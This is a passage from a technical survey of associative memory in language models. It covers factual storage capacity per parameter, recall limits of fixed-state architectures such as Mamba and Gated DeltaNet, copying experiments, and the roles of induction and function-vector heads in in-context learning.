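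Removing all the feed-forward layers did not change the 2-bit figure, though it reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures. Attention weights can evidently store facts too. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer Transformer can store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. They also analysed the training of a simplified model and found that it first learned to answer from the relation alone. At that stage, it would answer a question about anyone's birthplace with a common birthplace.

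In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of 64 tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves. They measured how many fewer bits are needed to encode the strings with the trained model than without it, and found a saving of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measure counts partial knowledge. Each token was one of 2,048, so a model that narrowed every token down to 1,024 possibilities would save 64 bits per string, yet would almost never reproduce one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and another family of Transformers, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

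In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and get every answer right. The larger models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The model for the biggest set, which had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, used vectors of only 19 numbers. Its attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 parameters. If those parameters had held all the facts, each would have stored about 150 bits, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, the list of trained vectors for the tokens, which had about 316,000 parameters.

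In another experiment that supports this, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 144, leaving far fewer vectors to store the facts in. The required vector length rose from 6 to about 46. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how such a model could work. Each subject's vector is a sum of codes for its attributes, and a small feed-forward network selects the one needed to answer the question. In this design, the feed-forward network reads the facts but does not store them. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, so they can't give every subject its own vector in the table.

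The figures for old and new memories look similar, but they measure different things:

| Memory | Bits | Per | What counts as recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willshaw's net | 0.69 | On/off switch | All correct lines, with about one false line |
| Gardner's bound | 2 | Connection of any precision | Every unit stays correct once the network is in the pattern |
| Linear memory, plain sum | 0.18 | Matrix weight | The right value scores highest |
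| Linear memory, best weights | 0.72 | Matrix weight | The right value scores highest |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's models | 2 | Parameter | Lower loss on names and facts |
| Basareh and colleagues' larger models | 2.04–2.19 | Parameter, including embeddings | Every answer ranks first |
| Morris and colleagues' models | About 3.6 | Parameter | Any saving in code length |

The two figures for linear memories come from multiplying the number of pairs at the limit by the $\log_2 N$ bits needed to name each value. They leave out the key and value vectors, which, with 48,600 pairs and $d = 1{,}024$, contain about 95 times as many numbers as the matrix. The linear figure of 0.72 is close to Willshaw's 0.69 by coincidence, since a matrix weight has many possible settings and a Willshaw switch has two. Likewise, the 2 bits in Gardner's bound and the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured have no known connection.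 Gardner's bound applies to the best possible connections in a network of threshold units, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured what gradient descent achieved in a Transformer with many layers.

Even the language-model figures are not interchangeable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter to support estimating models' undisclosed sizes from their factual knowledge. Storing the same number of bits would take 1.8 times as many parameters at 2 bits per parameter as at 3.6.

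Comparing the memories by how much they store per bit of hardware is fairer, though the standards of recall still differ. Allen-Zhu and Li could round their parameters to 8 bits without losing facts, so their models used about a quarter of the space. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, less than a fifth of the space. Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and only 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. Willshaw's net can use 69 per cent of its space, but only when it is very large and is given sparse random patterns. The language models had to learn their own keys and values, and Allen-Zhu and Li's also had to learn to read and write the sentences that contained the facts.

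## How much can a fixed-size memory recall from a long text?

A Transformer's list of keys and values takes a lot of memory and computation when the text is long, so researchers have built many language models that compress the text into a state of fixed size. Linear Transformers use an outer-product memory as this state, and state-space models such as Mamba do something similar. Fixing the size brings back the crosstalk that limited Kohonen's matrix in 1972.

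A head with keys and values of 64 numbers has a memory matrix of 4,096 entries. At most 64 keys can be orthogonal, so it can recall at most 64 pairs exactly. After it reads 10,000 tokens with random keys, the crosstalk is about $\sqrt{10{,}000/64} = 12.5$ times as large as the correct answer. Picking the best match from a known set of values tolerates more crosstalk, but the formulas for linear memories in the previous section still give only about 110 pairs for the plain sum and 350 for the best possible matrix. A Transformer head would keep 1.28 million numbers for the same text.

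A whole model has many such heads and doesn't need to store every token, but it must select what to store before it receives the query that will use it.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* directly tests the limit. Schlag and colleagues trained memories with 64-dimensional keys to store between 20 and 600 pairs. The keys were learned, so training could make them as nearly orthogonal as the space allowed. Linear attention still began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When a fixed function expanded each key to 128, 256 or 384 numbers before storage, errors began at roughly that many pairs instead. Softmax attention did best, although it struggled to reach a perfect score with more than 500 keys.

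### How recall became the standard test

Researchers later used the recall task from the 2014 Neural Turing Machine paper to help design language models. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave two-layer models strings like "a2 c4 b3 d1 a?", with 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 10. The model with attention got every answer right. Two state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86 and 78 per cent; guessing would score 25. In a second task, the models had to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in a 30-token string. S4D scored 35.6 per cent, and Gated State Spaces scored 6.8, barely above chance.

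Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not compare tokens across a sequence, and designed a layer called H3 to do so. H3 can shift each key forward by one position and multiply it by the value at that position. It then adds up these products over time and multiplies the total by a query. In effect, H3 is an outer-product memory with a built-in previous-token head. It scored 99.8 per cent on the letter-and-digit strings and 100 per cent on the marker task, and came within 0.4 points of a Transformer's perplexity on web text.

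Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that models without attention did not recall well in ordinary text, even though such models could pass the recall test. They trained 17 language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large text collection. Most of the models without attention were gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is, then multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. The gated convolutions' perplexity was up to 2.1 points worse than that of models with attention.

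To find where the models differed, Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text but rare in training, such as "Rice" in a second mention of "Tim Rice". These made up 6.4 per cent of all tokens and accounted for 82 per cent of the gap on average. At about 360 million parameters, a gated convolution model called Hyena had a perplexity of 3.83 on these tokens, against 1.98 for an attention model. On all other tokens, the two models were nearly equal, at 10.75 and 10.62. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the repeated pairs better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

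The method is rough because it counts only exact repeats and misses recall from a synonym. The 82 per cent is also an average over quite different models, and the share was about 40 per cent for a convolution without gates, which performed poorly on everything.

Arora and colleagues then made the synthetic task more like real text and called it multi-query associative recall. Whenever a token has occurred before, the model must output the token that followed it. After "a1 e5 c3", the model should answer the queries "c? a?" with 3, then 1. The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, and the queries come at varying distances from their pairs. Attention solved the task with vectors of 64 numbers at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only when their vectors were at least as long as the text.

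This looks like the crosstalk limit, but it also happens because a gated convolution uses the same distance weights for every text. Fixed weights are badly suited to finding a match that may be 9 tokens back in one sentence and 300 in another. When Arora and colleagues let the weights depend on where the matching tokens were, much shorter vectors were enough. *Zoology* is therefore good evidence that these models' weakness was recall, but weaker evidence that the cause was too little memory.

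### Copying

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) studied an even simpler memory task, in which the model reads a string and then has to repeat it.

For a model with a fixed-size state, there is a limit that follows from counting. Once the model has read the string, its copy depends only on its state. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ forms, so the model can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, so the share it gets right is at most

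$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

A random string of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains about 156,000 bits. A 64-by-64 matrix of 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, enough for at most 4,200 of those tokens. This limit applies whatever the update rule, whereas the crosstalk limit applies only to memories that add up products. Ordinary text contains fewer bits per token than random strings, so a good model could store more tokens of it in the same matrix.

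A two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings with few parameters. It finds the last $n$ tokens of its output in the input and copies the token that follows them, as an induction head does with one token. The method can fail only if some sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice. For a string of $L$ random letters, the chance of this is less than $L^2/26^n$, or 0.8 per cent for 300 letters and $n = 5$. The counting limit still applies to the Transformer, because its list of keys and values grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues point out that its memory use on this task is close to the minimum possible.

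They then trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the best Transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters nearly perfectly. That Transformer's accuracy dropped if a string contained the same sequence of five or more tokens twice, which suggests that it had learned the matching method with $n$ at about 5.

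Pretrained Mamba models showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues gave models an invented phone book with lines like "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general.

The order of the cue and the text matters a great deal. When the cue came before the string, Mamba and the LSTM did as well as the best Transformer, even on strings much longer than those in training. A model that has already processed the cue needs to store only what matches it, so a small state is enough.

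### Forgetting and overwriting

Enlarging the state can improve recall. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) varied the size of the state in several designs and found that a larger state recalled more within each design. But designs with states of the same size could differ considerably in recall, so recall also depends on how a model uses its memory. Enlarging a matrix also takes much more memory, because doubling the length of keys and values quadruples the number of entries.

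Another remedy is to forget. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, multiplies its whole memory by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each addition:

$$W_t = \alpha_t W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The model computes $\alpha_t$ from the current token, so it can learn to keep almost everything at some points in the text and clear the memory at others, for instance when the subject changes. If $\alpha_t$ stayed at 0.99, a pair would have 37 per cent of its original strength after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Older pairs would then cause little crosstalk, but the model could no longer recall them.

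The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues applied to linear attention in 2021, is more selective. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published it in 1960 as a way to train a network's weights. As an update for the memory, it is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The model computes the writing strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the key has length one and $\beta_t = 1$, the updated memory returns exactly $v_t$ for that key. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared recall error.

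Suppose that a passage mentions "Mr Potter" and "Mrs Dursley", and later "Mrs Weasley". Let the keys be $(0,\ 1)$ for "Mr" and $(1,\ 0)$ for "Mrs", and the values $(-1,\ 1)$ for "Potter", $(1,\ 1)$ for "Dursley" and $(1,\ -1)$ for "Weasley". The table shows what each memory returns after "Mrs Weasley", if $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ at that step and the earlier pairs are at full strength:

| Rule | New memory | "Mrs" returns | "Mr" returns |
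|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $W + v k^{\top}$ | $(2,\ 0)$ | $(-1,\ 1)$ |
| Forgetting gate | $\alpha W + v k^{\top}$ | $(1.5,\ -0.5)$ | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ |
| Delta rule | $W + \beta(v - Wk)k^{\top}$ | $(1,\ -1)$ | $(-1,\ 1)$ |
| Gated delta rule | $\alpha W + \beta(v - \alpha Wk)k^{\top}$ | $(1,\ -1)$ | $(-0.5,\ 0.5)$ |

The plain sum blends "Dursley" and "Weasley" into a vector that matches both equally well. The forgetting gate favours "Weasley", but it also weakens "Potter", which is unrelated to the change. The delta rule replaces "Dursley" with "Weasley" and leaves "Potter" as it was.

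It can do this without disturbing the other pair only because the two keys are orthogonal. When keys overlap, correcting one pair changes what the memory returns for the other, as happened to Ann when Ben changed his name. The delta rule doesn't raise the limit of $d$ exact pairs either. Once the keys in use span all $d$ dimensions, every further write changes what the memory returns for at least one of them.

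In tests by Schlag and colleagues, models using the delta rule learned to return the latest value for keys whose values changed repeatedly, while models using the plain sum failed. The delta rule also improved predictions of text from Wikipedia articles. In the smaller of two models, it cut perplexity from the plain sum's 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for a standard Transformer. The gap was much larger when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset. In the larger model, perplexity was then 29.4 with the delta rule and over 260 with the plain sum.

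The method was too slow to train at scale, because each write depends on the result of the one before. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, solved this by rewriting the memory as an ordinary sum of outer products with corrected values:

$$W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad u_t = \beta_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} u_i\,(k_i \cdot k_t)\Big)$$

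The inner sum is what the memory already returns for the new key. This form lets a computer process a block of tokens together using matrix multiplications, which its hardware does fastest. Yang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model of this type, called DeltaNet, on 100 billion tokens, and it predicted text better than Mamba.

DeltaNet has no quick way to clear its memory. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting gate, which gives the rule in the last row of the table. They compared three models of 1.3 billion parameters on tests that hide one item in a long text and ask for it at the end. These are the percentages of correct answers with about 4,000 tokens:

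| Model | Number in repeated filler | Number in essays | Long identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

When the filler text repeats, the delta rule soon has almost nothing new to write, so DeltaNet retains the hidden number, while Mamba2's memory of it keeps decaying. Essays keep adding new material, which accumulates in DeltaNet because nothing clears it. Gated DeltaNet does well on both kinds of text, though its gate makes it worse than plain DeltaNet on repeated filler. It also fails to recall most of the long identifiers, and its score for numbers hidden in essays falls from 92.2 to 29.6 at 8,000 tokens.

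Average prediction scores can hide this weakness. Gated DeltaNet predicted Wikipedia text better than a Transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 16.4 against 18.5. But on six tasks that required finding facts in real documents, it averaged 30.6 per cent, while the Transformer averaged 37.0 per cent.

### Keeping some attention

A hybrid model uses a fixed-size state in most layers and softmax attention in the rest. Fu and colleagues tested one in 2022 with attention in two of its 12 layers. Its perplexity on web text was 19.6, better than 20.6 for the Transformer and 21.0 for H3 alone.

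To test what attention layers contribute, Arora and colleagues added three to a gated convolution with about 360 million parameters. The layers acted only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, where there might be something to recall. Perplexity on repeated rare pairs fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the Transformer's 1.98. When attention acted at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity was 6.17. This is strong evidence that the gated convolution had done worse than the Transformer because of poor recall.

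The hybrids in *Gated Delta Networks* averaged 39.0 and 40.1 per cent on the six document tasks, beating the pure Transformer. Their attention reached back only 2,000 tokens, but the documents had been cut to that length, so it covered each one in full. The result therefore gives little evidence about recall from further back.

A hybrid in which a quarter of the layers use full attention needs about a quarter as much storage for keys and values as a Transformer. This storage still grows with the text, but more slowly. Brösamle names MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear, both from 2025, as production-scale models that mix the two types of layer.

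### Capacity or training?

A model can recall poorly because of how it was trained, even if its memory isn't full. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, argue that this explains many of the reported failures. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is crucial for these models. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates for each design. Okpekpe and Orvieto tried many more, in over 3,000 training runs. Attention worked over a wide range, but Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly within a narrow window, which a coarse search could miss.

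With a suitable learning rate, a two-layer Mamba solved multi-query recall on texts with many more tokens than its vectors had numbers. A single Mamba layer also succeeded on texts of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, using vectors of 64 numbers, while Hyena needed 1,024. A single attention layer failed at every width, as the theory of induction heads predicts. It reached 99 per cent accuracy once Okpekpe and Orvieto added a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before the head computes its keys. This convolution resembles the shifted keys that let one-layer models learn in context in Olsson and colleagues' experiments.

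The shape of the model also affected copying:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Comparing models with the same number of parameters can mislead if the extra parameters go into depth rather than width, because a wider Mamba has a larger state in each layer.

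Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they can be trained, not in what they can express. Their argument is strong for the disputed tests, which require little memory. Sixty-four pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 contain only 1,664 bits, which would fit in 52 32-bit numbers. The copying experiments with 300 letters needed even less. Jelassi and colleagues had themselves noted that the largest Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy.

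As a general claim, however, it is too strong, because no learning rate will fit 156,000 random bits into a state of 65,536. A matrix that only adds up products runs into crosstalk long before that point, so a linear lookup may fail even when the state has enough bits. Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that some recurrent models with short vectors remained well behind attention, even after careful tuning. Their experiments used synthetic tasks, and they have no proven explanation for the narrow window. They suspect the decay in Mamba and Mamba2, which weakens both the memory of distant tokens and the training signal from them. DeltaNet, which has no such decay, was as stable as a Transformer.

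### A memory that grows with the number of keys

In September 2026 Brösamle proposed a different compromise, latest exact match attention. It matches a query only to the most recent identical key, so each head can keep its pairs in a dictionary, a standard data structure for lookups. A new key adds an entry, and a repeated key overwrites the old entry. This has the same effect on "Mrs" as the delta rule at full strength, but no other entry changes, however many there are. The state grows with the number of distinct keys instead of the number of tokens. In a model with 834 million parameters, an average head held 1,700 entries after 16,000 tokens and 18,000 after 256,000.

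Generating a token takes one lookup and one insertion per head, so the speed stays roughly constant until the dictionary is nearly full. The dictionaries can be stored in a computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor. Lookup with 64-bit keys is close to recall by address, because a query that is wrong by a single bit finds nothing. Brösamle makes the comparison exact by proving that such a Transformer can simulate a standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer if it can write out intermediate steps, and that the modeled computer can simulate the Transformer efficiently.

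In tests of multi-query recall, two-layer models with 64-dimensional vectors recalled 4,096 pairs almost perfectly after training on only eight. Gated DeltaNet models of the same dimensions were trained on gradually longer lists, but failed once the lists had more pairs than their fixed-size state could hold.

Brösamle also tested what happens when one key has several values. The exact-match models returned the latest value, whereas softmax Transformers and Gated DeltaNet spread their predictions over all of the values. Gated DeltaNet's update rule can overwrite old values, but no key occurred twice among the training pairs, so training never required it to. In the experiment by Schlag and colleagues, values did change during training, and models with the delta rule learned to replace them.

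The larger language models gave a more mixed result. Brösamle measured how well they predicted the second token of a rare pair that had occurred earlier in the text, then replaced the earlier occurrence with random tokens to see how much it had helped. At the longest distances, the earlier occurrence typically made the right token eight times as probable for the exact-match model and twice as probable for Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet predicted these tokens better than the exact-match model at short distances, and softmax attention predicted them best at every distance.

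In the test with a number hidden in repeated filler, the exact-match model's dictionaries stop changing after as many repetitions as the model has layers, so more filler can't change its answer. Gated DeltaNet failed this test on long texts. Lack of room can't explain the failure, because one number and one repeated sentence would fit easily in its state.

Exact-match attention has training problems. About 10 per cent of the heads in the largest model never found a match, and training a smaller model on five times as much text worsened its recall of rare pairs. Training also uses a smooth approximation that compares every token with every earlier one, so the dictionary avoids these comparisons only during generation.

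## Is in-context learning just associative recall?

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for "the actual majority of all in-context learning in large transformer models". They included heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that predict either the token that followed the match or something similar to it. Their evidence for large models was indirect. It rested partly on the fact that many of their measurements changed smoothly with model size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

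Their claim uses the broad definition of in-context learning, based on falling loss. Many researchers use a narrower one, which covers only tasks learned from a few worked examples (few-shot tasks). *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) states that multi-query associative recall is not an in-context learning task, though it calls the two abilities highly related. The choice matters because experiments have given different answers for the two definitions.

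### Removing induction heads from larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, on few-shot tasks. In one task, the label was "Foo" for strings that repeat a pair of letters, such as "Q A Q A", and "Bar" for random letters. In another, it was "Foo" for a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier"). In this two-label version, no example shared a word with the query, so the model could not find the answer by matching identical words. A harder version had four kinds of word pair and four labels.

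They ranked the heads by how strongly each showed the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with those heads' average outputs on unrelated text. In Llama, 1 per cent is about ten heads. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task and number of examples | Model | Intact | Top 1% induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
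|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 | Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, 10 | InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 | Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 | InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

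The letter task may be flawed because induction heads respond to repetition, so they might help the model detect that "Q A Q A" repeats without helping it use the examples. A second experiment makes this less likely. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each label, colon and line break from attending to whatever had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Although the heads could still compare letters within a string, blocking the top 1 per cent of them in this way cut Llama's accuracy from 91.3 to 65.3 per cent. In InternLM2, blocking 3 per cent reduced accuracy more than removing the same heads did (to 61.2 per cent, against 72.5). A blocked head must still attend to something, so it may add misleading information.

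On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this gain by 63.8 per cent if they were induction heads and by 11.8 per cent if they were chosen at random. When the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, removing induction heads cut the gain by 113 per cent, so the model did worse with examples than without. But in hate-speech detection, removing induction heads reduced the gain no more than removing random ones.

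Removing a few heads has large effects. As Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, this shows that the heads play an important part but does not rule out that other components do too.

### Heads that carry the task

Suppose a prompt lists "hot → cold" and "tall → short" and ends with "fast →". The answer, "slow", is not in the prompt, so no attention head can copy it. Groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel independently found that in such cases a model's internal activity contains a compact summary of the task, now usually called a function vector.

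To find the heads that supply it, researchers first average each head's output over many antonym prompts. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt ("hot → short", "tall → cold"), so that the examples no longer show the task, and substitute the head's average output for its actual one. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head must supply information about the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) defines the function vector of a single prompt $p$ as the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token, and adds it to the model's internal vector $h$ on a prompt with no examples:

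$$v(p) = \sum_{a} a(p), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v(p),$$

where the sum runs over the chosen heads and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With an antonym vector added, a model can give antonyms without having seen any examples.

The model may still be recalling a pair it learned in training, with the examples providing part of the cue. As in a question about Ann's birthplace, the cue has two parts, here a word and a relation. The trained weights may link "fast" to "slow" as an antonym and to "rapide" as a French translation, so the word alone doesn't determine the answer. The function vector can supply the relation, and the weights then supply the answer.

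Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both types, and in the other five the overlap was only 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

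To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either type had about the same effect.

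The comparison is not quite even because Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by how well they restored correct answers on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads by where they attended in random text. Heads chosen for helping with some few-shot tasks will probably matter for others, even though the tasks used for selection and testing were separate. Still, the result counts heavily against the strong claim as applied to few-shot learning. If induction heads were responsible for most few-shot learning, sparing a small set of other heads should not have protected the model so well.

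Crosbie and Shutova did not control for this overlap, so some of the damage they found may have come from losing function vectors. Blocking attention to labels doesn't rule this out, because a function-vector head could also get its information from the labels. Crosbie and Shutova's tasks also differ from antonyms in that nothing in training links "grape shark" to "Foo". The model has to get that link from the prompt, which induction heads are good at.

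### What induction heads still do

Yin and Steinhardt found the reverse when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore help predict ordinary text.

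Induction heads may also help to form the function-vector heads that overtake them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads, well before the function-vector heads appeared. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

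They suggest that induction is a simpler method that makes the function-vector method easier to learn. Another possibility is that the same head does both jobs, and its induction score falls as it spreads its attention more widely. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, however, so induction cannot be a necessary stage for every head. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

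The balance between the two also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some started with few layers and grew by duplicating them during training, while others ran the same block of layers more than once. Removing induction heads hurt both kinds more than it hurt an ordinary model, both on few-shot tasks and at predicting later tokens. In the grown models, most of the strong induction heads came from duplicating heads that already showed the induction pattern early in training. Function-vector heads remained important too.

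Two other papers from 2026 complicate the comparison between head types. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from small open models and measured how well they completed copied text. In the smallest Pythia model, removing the head lowered the score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some of the heads that respond to the examples' labels make the correct answer less likely. Removing a whole group of heads therefore measures only their net effect.

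In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still based its causal argument for induction heads on attention-only models, and described the mechanism in larger models as more complex. Outside researchers cannot run the same tests on the leading commercial models because their weights are unpublished.

### An answer that no example contains

In-context regression is a simple task that a model cannot solve by copying from the prompt. The prompt contains pairs of numbers, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a new input, 3. If the rule is doubling, the answer is 6, but neither example contains a 6.

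Treat the inputs as keys and the outputs as values. Softmax attention returns an average of 2 and 4 with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output always lies between them:

| Method | Output for an input of 3 |
|---|---|
| Copy the value of the nearest example | 4 |
| Softmax attention, $\beta = 1$ | 3.91 |
| Softmax attention, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3.15 |
| Kernel regression, Gaussian of width 1 | 3.64 |
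| Fitted line | 6 |

Scaling up the values raises the maximum average, but that maximum is still finite for any fixed scale and set of examples, while the right answer keeps growing with the input. One softmax lookup therefore cannot apply the rule to every input, though later layers could do so by combining its output with the input.

The older linear memories do not have this ceiling. An outer-product memory of the two pairs stores the single number $2\times1 + 4\times2 = 10$, so a query of 3 returns 30, which is too large because the keys are not of length one. The pseudoinverse formula divides the stored number by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, leaving a weight of 2, and the query then returns 6. Finding the matrix that best turns keys into values is the same problem as fitting a line by least squares, so the pseudoinverse memory is a regression method.

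The same arithmetic describes a step of learning. Start with a weight of zero and measure its error on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ by half the sum of squared differences. One step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{so the prediction for } q \text{ is} \qquad wq = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i q).$$

This is linear attention multiplied by $\eta$. With $\eta = 1/5$, the step gives exactly $w = 2$. When inputs have several components and overlap, one step usually leaves errors, which are the crosstalk of a matrix memory, and further steps can reduce them. Kapl and colleagues report that earlier studies found that Transformers trained on restricted regression problems learn computations that resemble gradient descent. Transformers that reuse their layers can also solve such problems with far fewer parameters, as expected if each pass performs another step.

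For a query of 3, the linear memory returns 6, which was never stored or linked to 3. It uses the same associative mechanism that returns the stored 4 for a query of 2, but here it extends a rule instead of retrieving a stored item. For linear memories, then, storing pairs and learning a rule can be the same operation, and only the query determines whether the result looks like recall.

The two examples also fit more than one rule. For an input of 3, doubling gives 6, but "two to the power of $x$" fits the examples equally well and gives 8. A linear memory outputs 6 because it can represent only straight lines through zero. The rule a language model applies must depend on its design and training, so even a perfect record of the examples would not determine its answer.

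### Stretching the idea of recall

According to several theories, recall can involve more than looking up one item. These theories are informative to the extent that they specify what the network stores and what serves as the cue, and would be wrong if the network did something else.

The memory model of Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, stays closest to ordinary recall. It reads objects followed by labels, then an object whose label is missing. It has no trained weights. Each token's key mixes the token with the one before it, which counts double:

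$$k_i = \frac{2x_{i-1} + x_i}{3}$$

The query is the final object in the same mixture, with zero in place of the missing label. It matches the earlier copy of the object at two positions, the object's own and its label's, but the match at the label is twice as strong, so picking the best match returns the label. With vectors of at least 50 numbers, the model was almost perfect, even when the objects varied slightly between appearances.

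In this model the values are the tokens themselves. When Burns and colleagues imposed the same restriction on a Transformer by removing its value matrices, it performed much worse and its training became unstable. Keeping the matrices and adding the first layer's values to the second layer's worked better. With this change, a two-layer Transformer acquired in-context learning sooner than an unmodified one, and sooner than one in which queries or keys were added instead. Language models with 8 million and 1 billion parameters also improved. This shows that an idea from associative memory can suggest a useful design. But the improvement is weak evidence about how ordinary Transformers learn from context, because the added connection also gives the error signal another route through the network during training.

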